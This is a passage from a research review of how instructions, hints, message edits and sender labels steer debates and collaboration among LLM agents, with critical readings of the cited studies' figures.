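Another way to get agents to agree is to tell them that agreement is part of their task. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried this in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), using 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models chose one of five verdicts: the poster is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little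 information. Both models answered at the same time, and if their verdicts differed, each read the other's reasoning and answered again, for up to four rounds.

The original system prompt made the correct verdict the "number one priority" and told agents not to adopt an incorrect one just to reach consensus. A "balanced" version made consensus and correctness equally important and let agents change their verdicts to reach consensus if that seemed reasonable. An "adversarial" version put convincing the opponent first. The agents had these goals from the start, so the results apply to standing instructions rather than ones given during the conversation.

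| Pair | Original | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

*Share of dilemmas on which the pair had not agreed after four rounds.*

With adversarial goals, the agents changed their verdicts less often and more debates ended without consensus. With balanced goals, all three models changed their verdicts more often, GPT-4.1 most of all. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not rise with balanced goals, but in their figures it rose in both pairings that included GPT-4.1. In the third pairing it fell by 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since they ran each experiment only once.

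GPT-4.1 was probably the obstacle to agreement. Under the original goals, it changed its first verdict on 3.1 percent of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6 percent against Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs on 28 to 41 percent. Making GPT-4.1 more flexible would break many deadlocks. Claude and Gemini were already flexible, and because they answered simultaneously, each could also adopt the other's verdict in the same round and they would still disagree.

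Deleting the goals from the prompt had no effect on how often agents changed their verdicts, so the models seem to do by default roughly what the original wording instructed.

The order of speaking mattered more than the goals. In a separate set of debates, the models answered in turn, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time when Claude went first, but only 40 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict in simultaneous debates, but it usually followed Claude's when it answered second. Letting Claude speak first therefore makes these two models more likely to agree, though much of that agreement will be GPT-4.1 copying Claude.

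Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked agents to emphasise empathy and understanding. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each message with up to five values from a list of 48. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, the share of messages appealing to empathy rose from 26.2 to 49.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 29.7 to 40.3 percent for Claude. Across all pairings, the increases were between 29 and 95 percent of the original rate. (The paper's percentages are smaller because they are relative to the steered rate.) Debates lasted about as many rounds as before, and agents changed their verdicts about as often.

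### How a prompt changes the weight of other agents' answers

A supervisor may instead want more dispute, because a group can agree quickly on something wrong. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), agents soon agreed on a decision that was biased in a consistent direction. For example, when several copies of GPT-4 judged chatbots' answers, they favoured GPT-4's own. Making the models' word choice more random weakened the consensus and the bias.

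Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, tried to weaken the pull of the majority with an instruction. They describe that pull with a formula for the probability that agent $a_i$ gives reply $r$ in round $k$:

$$P_{a_i}(r \mid C^{(k-1)}, p) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{in}}(r \mid q, p)\; \exp\!\big(\beta(p)\, S_{\text{con}}(r, C^{(k-1)})\big)$$

- $C^{(k-1)}$ is the debate up to the previous round, $q$ is the question, and $p$ is the prompt that tells agents how to debate.
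- $P_{\text{in}}$ stands for independent reasoning: the probability that the agent would give this reply without any influence from the others.
- $S_{\text{con}}$ is the conformity score, which is higher the more closely the reply matches what other agents have said.
- $\beta(p)$ is the weight on that score, and it depends on the prompt.
- $Z$ rescales the results so that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

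If $\beta$ is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the other agents' answers have no influence. A positive $\beta$ makes popular answers more likely, and a negative $\beta$ makes them less likely. Cui and colleagues assume that $\beta$ is positive under a neutral prompt, larger when the prompt encourages agreement with the majority, and possibly negative when it encourages criticism.

Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime, which it is not, because 7 × 13 = 91. Working alone, an agent would answer "not prime" with probability 0.6 and "prime" with probability 0.4. All the other agents have said "prime", so let the conformity score be 1 for "prime" and 0 for "not prime". With $\beta = 1$, "prime" gets $0.4 \times e^{1} \approx 1.09$ and "not prime" gets $0.6 \times e^{0} = 0.6$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.69, gives a probability of 64 percent for "prime" and 36 percent for "not prime".

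| Prompt | $\beta$ (invented values) | "Prime" (wrong) | "Not prime" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages agreement | 2 | 83% | 17% |
| Neutral | 1 | 64% | 36% |
| Removes all influence | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Encourages criticism | −1 | 20% | 80% |

The critical prompt helps here only because the majority is wrong. If the number were 97, which is prime, the critical prompt would, by the same arithmetic, cut the agent's chance of a correct answer from 64 to 20 percent. Cui and colleagues write that a negative weight pushes replies towards independent reasoning, but this holds only until $\beta$ reaches zero. Below zero, the agent avoids popular answers because they are popular.

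Cui and colleagues assume the sign of $\beta$ rather than measure it, so their formula is only a way of thinking about prompts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a model of the same general form to their debates, with an extra term for an agent's tendency to repeat its own last verdict. Each agent that had already chosen a verdict in the current round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.20, Gemini's by 5.21 and Claude's by only 1.03. These correspond to weights of about 2.2, 1.7 and 0.03 in the formula. An instruction not to follow the majority would therefore have a strong tendency to counteract in GPT-4.1 and almost none in Claude, at least when the agents speak in turn.

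Cui and colleagues warn the agents that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers, although the main experiments included none. Each agent must identify specific errors in the others' reasoning and may not cite majority opinion as a reason to change its answer. If it can't tell who is right, it must keep its own answer. The software adds this instruction, along with the other agents' answers, after each agent has answered alone, but the wording is the same for every question.

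To separate the effect of the instruction from the rest of their method, the researchers tested it with two ways of choosing the group's answer, a majority vote and a scoring rule that rewards answers agents switch to and penalises those they abandon. After one round of debate, the instruction raised accuracy from 54.1 to 55.7 percent with the vote and from 61.4 to 64.4 percent with the scoring rule. After two rounds, accuracy with the vote was 62.7 percent without the instruction and 62.5 percent with it, a difference of one question in 480. Most of FREE-MAD's improvement therefore comes from the scoring rule.

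The average combines gains and losses. After two rounds with the majority vote, the instruction raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 62.5 to 70 percent but lowered it on MATH500, a set of harder problems, from 58.75 to 53.75 percent. Each set had 80 questions, so the differences were six and four questions. In one case where the instruction backfired, the agents had to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by shifting each letter back three places. One agent correctly got "ENCRYPTED WORD", but an agent with the critical instruction wrongly claimed that this solution contained an error and answered "ENCRYPTED ENCRYPTED".

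Cui and colleagues' instruction lets an agent decide whether the others are wrong, whereas Qian privately instructed an agent to oppose the others whether or not they were wrong. The agent had to keep the tone that the software had assigned, and could not mention the assignment or merely quibble about wording. A supervisor can therefore order either a polite or a hostile dispute.

### Keeping a scene on its plot

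Steering a conversation's subject is a different problem, because the agents should stay on topic but still decide for themselves what to say. Researchers have worked on this in *interactive drama*, where models play the characters in a story and a person can join in.

In *IBSEN* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one agent is the director and the others are actors. The director has a list of plot objectives, such as "assistant Berta tells Hedda and George that the press conference is about to start". For each objective, it writes an outline and turns it into a few lines of script, which also determines who speaks next. It then instructs the next actor, reads the actor's reply and judges whether the scene has reached the objective. If it has, the director moves on to the next objective; otherwise, it continues with the script.

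Each of the director's instructions contains the outline, a short synopsis of the actor's next line and a few keywords about how to play it. This is a compromise, because when Han and colleagues gave the actors their scripted lines, the actors often repeated them word for word, while actors left entirely to themselves could stray from the plot.

A human player can say anything at any turn. Unless the player's action completes the objective, the director keeps the objective but replaces the outline and script with new ones that take account of what the player did. In one scene, the player, as a journalist, shouts "W-Wait!" while Berta is hurrying the couple to the press conference. Berta apologises and insists that they must go. In another, the player tells a fellow journalist that Hedda supplied the pistol used in a suicide. The press conference still takes place, but a different journalist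 there asks Hedda about the rumour.

Han and colleagues tested the system on a play adapted from Ibsen's *Hedda Gabler*, with 14 objectives. In ten performances without a player, the director judged that the actors had reached 129 of the 140 objectives within nine turns. Human judges disagreed with about 18 percent of its decisions that an objective had been reached, so the true number is probably lower. In five performances with a player, the director usually reached its objectives when the player seldom intervened, but did so less often when the player intervened a lot.

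In five performances, the actors didn't receive the instructions. ChatGPT, acting as judge, scored these lower for both plot and characterisation, which is the best evidence that the instructions themselves mattered, though the differences were fairly small. Instructions influenced events more reliably than feelings. When the script required Hedda to be devastated by her husband's academic plans, she called them "wonderful news". The system ran on GPT-3.5, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

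A year later, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama*, allowed the plot to change. Every five steps, the director reviews what the player has been doing and may alter one unfinished plot point or add a new one. Without this limit, the model tended to rewrite too much and introduce events unrelated to the story. Ten people and ten GPT-4o agents played a detective story with and without this feature, and human raters scored the results from 1 to 5. With the feature, scores rose from 3.5 to 4.0 for the player's influence on the story and from 3.3 to 4.0 for characters responding to the player's intentions. The score for the story's completeness was little changed, going from 4.2 to 4.3.

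Some of the changes went wrong. When a player told a character called Masako that she didn't look well, the director had her pass a note reading "There is danger here", which gave away a key event from the next scene. When another player asked whether anyone liked tennis, the director added a tennis court to the station where the story takes place, although the drama had none.

In *OPEN-THEATRE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented a toolkit that can replace the separate actors with a single "global actor" that speaks for every character under the director's guidance. They compared this with the older arrangement and with one model doing everything.

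| Arrangement | Plot adherence | Coordination | Character consistency | Model calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Director and separate actors | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Director and one global actor | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

*Scores from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4o after AI agents had played three dramas, with the toolkit's memory system switched on.*

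Separate agents stayed in character best but followed the plot least well. Each has its own context and may interpret an instruction differently, whereas a single model writing everyone's lines doesn't depend on other agents to follow the instruction. If staying on the subject is all that matters, a single model may be the best choice.

### Editing a teammate's reply

Experiments so far have either used instructions fixed in advance or tested a whole steering system. In *TEXTCRAFT*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) intervened in conversations that had already gone badly. TextCraft is a strategy game in which models collect resources, train soldiers and try to destroy their opponents' command centres. In the two-against-two version, each player has its own army, and teammates can send each other messages that arrive one time step later.

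The researchers set teams that could chat against silent teams of the same two models. Their strongest pair, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, won only 6 of 24 games when it could chat, and lost all eight on a map called King of the Hill. In all eight, the two models agreed on a bad plan to save up for an extra command centre, which would have brought in more resources later but left them short of soldiers. By tick 50, the chatting team had produced military units worth 320 on average, compared with 541 for the silent team. False information did not cause the losses, since the researchers checked 33 claims about whether a barracks was ready and found that none was false.

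Artiles and colleagues replayed three of these games with the same starting conditions. Another language model read the chat, and whenever one player proposed an extra command centre, it edited the teammate's next message before delivery. It added an objection at the start, removed any support for the plan and left the rest unchanged. In one game, Fable said it would save for a command centre on the hill. Astra replied that it was securing the hill with two marauders, a type of soldier, and needed a command centre there too. The version Fable received began "do not save for or build a hill CC" and then mentioned only the marauders. The editing model changed 16 messages across the three games, all between ticks 30 and 50. Nobody changed the players' orders or anything on the silent side.

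The team now kept producing soldiers. Its military production by tick 50 rose to 547, compared with 510 for its opponents, and its unspent resources fell from 334 to 170. The teammates also used the chat to name targets and time joint attacks. Both teammates had targeted 17 of the 56 enemy units the team destroyed, compared with 1 of 24 for the silent team. The team that chatted won all three games.

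The paper reports a probability of 0.006 that chance would produce a difference as large as three wins in three games against none in eight. That calculation treats the two sets of games as independent, but the three edited games are replays of games in the other set. The result is still unlikely to be pure luck, particularly as production changed well before the games ended. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because a team with only a 37 percent chance of winning each game would win three in a row about 5 percent of the time.

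Three games also can't show which part of the edit worked. Artiles and colleagues attribute the turnaround to removing the agreement, but the edited messages also contained a direct order, which was good strategic advice. Deleting the agreement without adding an objection would have separated the two effects. The researchers didn't replay the games with harmless edits to check whether altering the messages had any effect in itself. They also chose the map and pair of models for which the link between the plan and the defeats was strongest.

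Changing the timing of messages also helped. In another eight games on the same map, the researchers left the messages unedited but let the teammates exchange them before choosing their orders for each tick, and the same pair won five.

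## Can a hint given midway make the group's answer more accurate?

The edited messages in TextCraft contained good strategic advice, which may be why they worked. A supervisor who wants a group to answer correctly also has to supply a good hint. In the main test of the most direct experiment, correct hints raised accuracy modestly. In a smaller test, wrong hints lowered accuracy more than correct hints raised it. All the hints came from a model that had the right answer in its prompt.

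### A simulated clinic

Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated consultations based on 214 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Five agents took part, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- The patient agent has the case history and answers questions about its symptoms.
- The doctor agent asks the questions, can order tests and gives the final diagnosis.
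- The measurement agent returns the test results.
- The specialist agent advises the doctor.
- The priming agent writes the hint.

The doctor talks with the patient for ten turns and can then consult a specialist for up to five more. After each turn, the doctor names its best diagnosis so far.

The researchers first ran all the cases without hints to find where the diagnosis changed suddenly. Their software turned each diagnosis into an embedding and computed its cosine similarity with the previous one, the same measure Reza used for final stances. A *fault point* was a turn whose similarity was in the lowest tenth of all turns, below about 0.546. If a case had several, the researchers chose the one with the lowest similarity. They then reran the case with a hint inserted there, just before the doctor's turn. They kept the randomness of the models' output very low, so the two runs should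 have been nearly identical up to the hint.

A language model, the priming agent, writes all the hints that Liu and colleagues call "human interventions". The software gives it the correct diagnosis. It writes one of four kinds of hint, naming either the correct category of disease or a wrong one, with or without two or three sentences of reasons. For a patient with an epidermoid cyst on the neck, the correct hint was "I think you should consider Dermatology. Subcategory: Cutaneous Cysts."

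In the main test, the doctor's final diagnosis was right in 50 percent of cases without a hint. A correct hint raised this to 56 percent, and a correct hint with reasons to 60 percent. Both kinds of wrong hint lowered it to 48 percent. The test seems to have used 50 cases, so the gains amount to three and five correct diagnoses, and the loss to one. The paper calls the effects nearly symmetrical, but the gains are three to five times the loss. Even when the hint nearly named the disease, the doctor still got at least 40 percent of cases wrong.

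| Where the hints came | Cases | No hint | Correct | Correct, with reasons | Wrong | Wrong, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault point (main test) | about 50 | 50 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Patient phase only | 25 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Specialist phase only | 25 | 60 | 60 | 52 | 40 | 48 |
| Both phases | 25 | 60 | 76 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| One of three fault points | 25 | 19.0 | 55.6 | 57.1 | 44.4 | 35.7 |
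| Two of three | 25 | 19.0 | 48 | 48 | 44 | 32 |
| All three | 25 | 19.0 | 56 | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Where the diagnosis was furthest from the truth | 21 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 28.6 |

*Percentage of correct final diagnoses. Case numbers are those the paper gives, except in the first row.*

Wrong hints looked much more harmful in the tests by phase. In the patient phase, a wrong hint cut accuracy from 60 to 32 percent, or from 15 correct diagnoses to 8. All six wrong-hint conditions fell at least 12 percentage points below the baseline, and only two of the six correct-hint conditions rose above it, one by a single case. In the paper's table, wrong hints did more harm in the patient phase, although the paper describes the specialist phase as more fragile to them.

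Giving more hints made little difference. Accuracy was between 48 and 60 percent whether the doctor received one, two or three correct hints. Three wrong hints without reasons did somewhat more harm than fewer did, but when wrong hints came with reasons, the harm was about the same regardless of their number.

### Where the headline figures come from

According to the paper's abstract, correct hints improved accuracy by up to 40 percent, while incorrect or biased ones reduced it by up to 6 percent. The 6 percent matches another test with 50 cases, in which the priming agent gave wrong hints supported by biased reasoning, such as overconfidence or anchoring on an early impression. The overconfident hint did the most harm, reducing accuracy from 50 to 44 percent. The abstract's figure leaves out the 28-percentage-point drop in the patient phase.

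The 40 percent figure is harder to trace, because no comparison in the tables gives exactly that number. The nearest are a rise of 41 points with three correct hints, from 19.0 to 60 percent, and a rise of 38.1 points in the test with 21 cases, from 19.0 to 57.1 percent. The figure can't be a relative gain on one of the other baselines either, since the largest such gain, from 60 to 76 percent, is only 27 percent.

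Both of the nearest comparisons depend on the 19.0 percent baseline. That number can't come from 25 cases, because accuracy would then be a multiple of 4 percent. It matches 4 out of 21, so the researchers seem to have reused the baseline from the 21-case test for the 25-case tests. With this baseline, even wrong hints appear to nearly double accuracy. The paper suggests that a wrong hint can prompt the doctor to re-evaluate, but a misplaced baseline is a simpler explanation.

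The 21-case test does have a suitable baseline. The doctor made 4 correct diagnoses at baseline, 6 with a wrong hint, 7 with a correct hint alone, and 12 with a correct hint and reasons. But the researchers picked these cases because the doctor's diagnosis was at some point far from the right one, so hints had many wrong answers to fix and few correct ones to spoil. The test is reasonable evidence that a well-argued correct hint can correct a diagnosis that has gone wrong, but it does not show what hints would do on average.

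One of the paper's examples includes a rise from a baseline of 32 percent to 76 percent, but none of the tables has that baseline. The 32 percent figure appears as the accuracy after a wrong hint in the patient phase, so the example may be comparing correct hints with wrong ones.

The size of these effects determines how reliable a supervisor has to be. If a correct hint gains $g$ percentage points, a wrong one loses $l$, and the supervisor's hint is correct with probability $p$, giving hints pays on average when

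$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

In the main test, hints with reasons raised accuracy by 10 points when they were right and lowered it by 2 when they were wrong, so even a supervisor who was right only one time in five would do more good than harm. In the patient phase, right hints raised accuracy by 4 points and wrong ones lowered it by 28, so the supervisor would have to be right about 88 percent of the time for the hints to help on balance. These results come from small samples in a single study, and they support almost opposite advice on whether a supervisor should give hints.

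It is also unclear whether fault points are good moments for a hint. Many of them fall in turns 2, 3 and 11, when the doctor has just heard its first facts or has just begun talking to the specialist. A large change of diagnosis is normal at those points and often an improvement. Over the first three turns, the share of cases in which the doctor's leading diagnosis was right rose from 43.9 to 52.3 percent.

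Liu and colleagues also gave hints naming a medical specialty at a fixed moment, between the patient and specialist phases, without looking for fault points. Accuracy was 25.4 percent without a hint, 28.8 percent with a correct hint, and 30.2 percent with a correct hint that included reasons. With wrong hints, it was 26.9 percent without reasons and 29.7 percent with them. The main test had a very different baseline, so comparing the two tests can't show whether targeting helps. The paper describes 1,061 scenarios, close to five times 214, so each of the five percentages probably comes from about 210 runs, and the smaller differences mean little. But a wrong hint with reasons did about as well as a correct one, so part of the benefit may come from any message that makes the doctor reconsider. A control run with a neutral message would have tested this.

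### How hints change the consultation

In the main test, correct hints made the doctor more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. Ending early saves time if the hint is right, but it removes the specialist's chance to correct a wrong one.

After wrong hints, the doctor requested more medical tests and disagreed more often with the specialist. Every kind of biased hint also increased the average number of diagnoses considered, from 8.75 without a hint to as many as 9.68. The extra possibilities sometimes helped. In the main test, all four kinds of hint beat the baseline when the right diagnosis only had to be among the doctor's top three. Wrong hints did not increase medical testing in the fixed-moment test, where the doctor ordered an average of 0.8 tests both with wrong hints and with no hint.

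The transcripts suggest that a wrong hint does most harm when it is plausible. One patient had a rectal mass and daily bleeding, and the priming agent suggested diabetes three times. The doctor ignored it and kept asking about the mass and its effects. Another patient was confused, feverish and stiff, and the hint was viral encephalitis. The doctor called this an important consideration, but the patient took haloperidol, so the doctor returned to the correct diagnosis, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs. In a third case, an infant had a swollen abdomen and was feeding poorly. After a hint about abdominal tumours, the doctor asked about lumps and bruising, missed the signs of a bowel disorder called Hirschsprung disease and made the wrong diagnosis.

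### Help from someone who does not know the answer

In practice, a supervisor who asks the group a question rarely knows the answer. *Position*, a 2025 paper subtitled "Human Don't need to Know the Answer to Help", proposes that when agents disagree, a language model summarises the dispute as a choice between two sides and a person picks one. According to the abstract, these choices can steer the debate towards more accurate answers even when the person is not an expert, but it gives no figures for the size of the benefit.

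Whether the method helps depends on how well the agents settle disagreements on their own. Suppose they disagree on 30 percent of questions and settle half of those disagreements correctly. A person who picks the right answer 60 percent of the time would then raise overall accuracy by 3 percentage points. If the agents settled 70 percent of their disagreements correctly, the same person would lower it by 3 points. The person also can't help when all the agents agree on a wrong answer, because the person is not asked to choose.

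Research on debates with human judges makes it plausible that people can choose well between arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges had less information than the two debaters, but were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The judges were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and they answered 94 percent of those correctly. A supervisor could therefore ask people to step in only when they are fairly sure. Judges who could interact with the debaters were no more accurate, which suggests that a non-expert adds more by choosing between arguments than by questioning the agents.

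*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise reports that debate corrected human judges' mistaken beliefs far more often than it reversed their correct ones. A single adviser made the judges more confident but no more accurate. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged, so a weaker model may not be a good substitute for the person. In both studies the judge's choice was the final outcome, but in *Position* it goes back to the agents, which still have to act on it.

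In *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), real people steered a medical discussion among agents. The 12 participants, who had clinical training or experience, each worked on two rare-disease cases, one with a workspace that displayed the agents' disagreements and let them send a correction to a single agent, and the other with a plain transcript and a text box. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their ability to correct a specific agent at 5.83 with the workspace and 3.67 without it. Half of them said the displayed conflicts showed them where their own knowledge was needed. But their confidence in the diagnosis was only slightly higher with the workspace, at 5.67 against 5.42, and they rated their own performance the same both times. Kuai and colleagues did not report whether the diagnoses were correct, so greater control may not have produced better answers.

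Another hint that can be given without knowing the answer is a general challenge to the group's agreement. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dissenting agent, the Catfish Agent, that interrupts medical agents when they seem to be agreeing too soon. It looks for overlooked diagnoses and weak justifications, and its objections grow stronger as the others converge. On nine sets of hard medical questions, the full system scored an average of 12.7 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1, the best earlier model. Because this compares a team of agents with a single model, it doesn't isolate the effect of dissent.

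The case against early agreement is also weaker than it looks. Agents in an older system, MedAgents, agreed without real discussion on 64 percent of all MedQA questions. Such agreement was slightly less common among the questions they got wrong, at 61.9 percent, though Wang and colleagues attribute those mistakes to it. Interrupting early agreement would disturb correct answers as well as wrong ones.

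Hu makes a more general version of this point in *One Axis, No Brake*. Pressure from other agents can correct a wrong answer or overturn a right one. To block only the harmful changes, the software has to know whether the agent was already correct, as does a supervisor with a hint, because a change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right.

### Challenging the answer after the discussion

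A supervisor could also wait for the group to finish and then ask whether its answer is right. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, tested this with agents based on Meta's Llama 3 models. After the group decided, the software prompted each agent separately to accept or replace the answer.

The agents challenged about 20 percent of the decisions on most of the question sets when they had only the answer. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, they challenged about 70 percent. The rate dropped to around 10 percent when they could also read the discussion. Kaesberg concludes that the discussion helps the agents understand the solution. The discussion might also persuade them of a wrong solution, and none of the tests paired a deliberately wrong answer with a discussion that argued for it.

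On average, the challenges changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by roughly 3 to 6 percent on StrategyQA and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, and did not change significantly on the two sets of general-knowledge questions. The agents could recognize many errors, rejecting about 60 percent of deliberately wrong answers to the general-knowledge questions and 99 percent on SQuAD 2.0. But a group's actual mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones. Asking agents to reconsider also causes changes by itself, as it did with Hao and colleagues' agents.

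*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared advice at the end of a run with a correction in the middle. It studied failed runs of Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator agent plans the work and instructs agents that browse the web and do other tasks. A language model read the record of a failed run, guessed where it went wrong and rewrote the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. The software then restored the run to that point and continued with the new text. These corrected attempts succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on a set of difficult research questions, 27.5 percent on easier questions from the same benchmark, and 49 percent with a different team that solved maths problems.

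For the difficult research questions, the researchers also tried two kinds of criticism at the end of the run. In one, the model criticised the final answer and revised it. In the other, the software sent the criticism to the team as a message and let the team work for another round. Neither fixed any of the 26 failed runs. Ma and colleagues say that by the end, a long and confused record separates the original error from the answer, and criticising the answer can't undo that.

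The comparison somewhat favours the midway corrections, because the system tried about four points in each failed run and repeated each attempt three times. A second attempt can also succeed by luck, and neither kind of final criticism measures how often this happens, because neither replays the middle of the run. The corrections often failed because the agents did not carry them out. In one case, the instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen.

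### Are less committed models easier to redirect?

Liu and colleagues assume that an agent is easiest to influence when its diagnosis has just changed. Their experiment doesn't test this, but one with a single agent comes close to doing so. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down.

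The researchers cut the reasoning short at 240 points and made the model choose immediately, which gave them the probability of each move. They then added a sentence to the reasoning asserting that the second most likely move was correct, and measured the probabilities again. The table covers the 201 cases in which the model had eventually made a different move from that one.

| Probability of the model's eventual move before the sentence | Share that switched to the suggested move |
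|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the model's preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases, so the suggestion's effect came from its content. A sentence supporting the move the model already preferred raised that move's average probability from 75.7 to 98.9 percent.

Less committed models were easier to redirect, but even a strongly committed one switched more often than not. The correlation between confidence and switching was −0.42, but it shrank to −0.18 after controlling for how far the reasoning had progressed, so part of the apparent effect of confidence was due to timing. The model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In nearly all cases this happened before the text stated a decision, usually more than 500 tokens before. A supervisor who waits for an agent to announce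 its decision will usually miss the point when the agent is easiest to redirect.

The test is a limited guide to groups for two reasons. The added sentence was part of the model's own reasoning, and a message from someone else might be easier to reject. The model also had to choose straight after the sentence, so it had no chance to reconsider the way Liu's doctor did with encephalitis. Redirecting the model also wouldn't necessarily improve its answers. At the points where Okcu and colleagues measured its preference, the model already preferred one of the best moves 76.7 percent of the time, so a sentence promoting its second choice would often lead to a worse move.

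Seeing its own earlier answer can also keep an agent committed to it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted agents unanimously gave wrong answers to factual questions. The model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 percent of questions when its own earlier answer was in its context, and on 89 percent when the researchers hid that answer. A supervisor could hide an agent's earlier answer to help it abandon a mistake, but this would also leave the agent open to other agents' mistakes.

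A correct hint helps little if the model can't do the rest of the work. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested 15 models, each working alone. Ten of them were given the beginning of a stronger model's correct reasoning on maths problems that they almost never solved. On the problems common to all ten, none solved more than 9.2 percent. Misleading text, taken from the model's own reasoning about a different problem, had a larger effect. When it was inserted into maths problems that all 15 models had always solved, average accuracy fell to 74.9 percent. Models that were better at maths weren't necessarily better at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest of the 15 at maths, recovered only 33.4 percent of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 percent of the time.

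Guidance worked better on coding problems, where up to 47.3 percent of attempts succeeded, but most of that guidance already contained the answer. The correct hints in Liu's clinic nearly give away the answer too, because hearing "cutaneous cysts" leaves the doctor few diagnoses to choose from.

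## Does it matter who the instruction comes from?

A message can influence an agent through the answer it states, the reasons it gives, or the label that identifies the sender. Suppose the town's supervisor writes, under the name "Moderator", that the ferry is the better choice because it costs a third as much. If agent C then switches to the ferry, the cause may be the recommendation, the cost argument or the label. Several experiments change one of these while keeping the others fixed. They suggest that a label has little effect when it only names the kind of sender, but can have a large effect when it describes the sender as competent.

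### The stated answer and the reasons for it

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent draft an answer and send it to a second agent that had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database's structure. The second agent answered correctly in 2,667 cases without the draft, but got 297 of these (11 percent) wrong when it saw the draft. The share reached 32 percent for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 failures the researchers examined, the second agent gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

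To find out what the agent was following, the researchers reversed the message's conclusion but kept its citations and step-by-step format. Across 11 combinations of model and question set, replacing a right conclusion with a wrong one always lowered accuracy, and replacing a wrong one with a right one always raised it. Because these edits also altered some of the reasoning, the researchers ran a stricter test that changed only the final answer and the sentence stating the conclusion. This had a detectable effect in four of nine combinations. A stated answer can therefore influence an agent even when the reasoning beside it supports a different answer, but it has more influence when the reasoning supports it.

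Agents abandoned correct answers about equally often whether the software presented the message as a teammate's, as unverified tool output, or with no source, though one of the two question sets was too small to rule out a modest effect. Explicitly telling agents to put the evidence first didn't help either. Telling the agent exactly where the draft had gone wrong helped, a general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help.

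*Who Convinced Whom?* separates answers from reasons in debates among three copies of a small open model. If an agent's previous answer is $X$ and another agent's is $Y$, the following quantity measures how far the agent leans towards $Y$:

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

When $m$ rises by 1, the odds of $Y$ against $X$ multiply by about 2.7. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the other agents' bare answers raised $m$ by 0.59, which multiplied the odds by 1.8. Their reasoning without the final-answer line raised $m$ by 1.31, which multiplied the odds by 3.7. Reasoning made up 69 percent of the two increases in $m$ combined, and 60 percent with Gemma 4 E4B. This probably overstates the effect of argument, because a paragraph of reasoning often reveals its conclusion even without the last line.

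An argument also doesn't have to be good to be persuasive. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that the length and rhetorical style of other agents' arguments both influenced the agent that made the final decision.

*Who Convinced Whom?* also tests at what point an agent changes its answer. The researchers selected turns in which an agent had changed its answer and returned to the point where it had read the other agents' messages but had not yet written anything. They supplied the start of the final-answer line, which forced the model to answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it had originally written.

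| Model | Changes during debate | Changes when reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

*Share of changed answers that the model already gave when forced to answer before writing any reasoning.*

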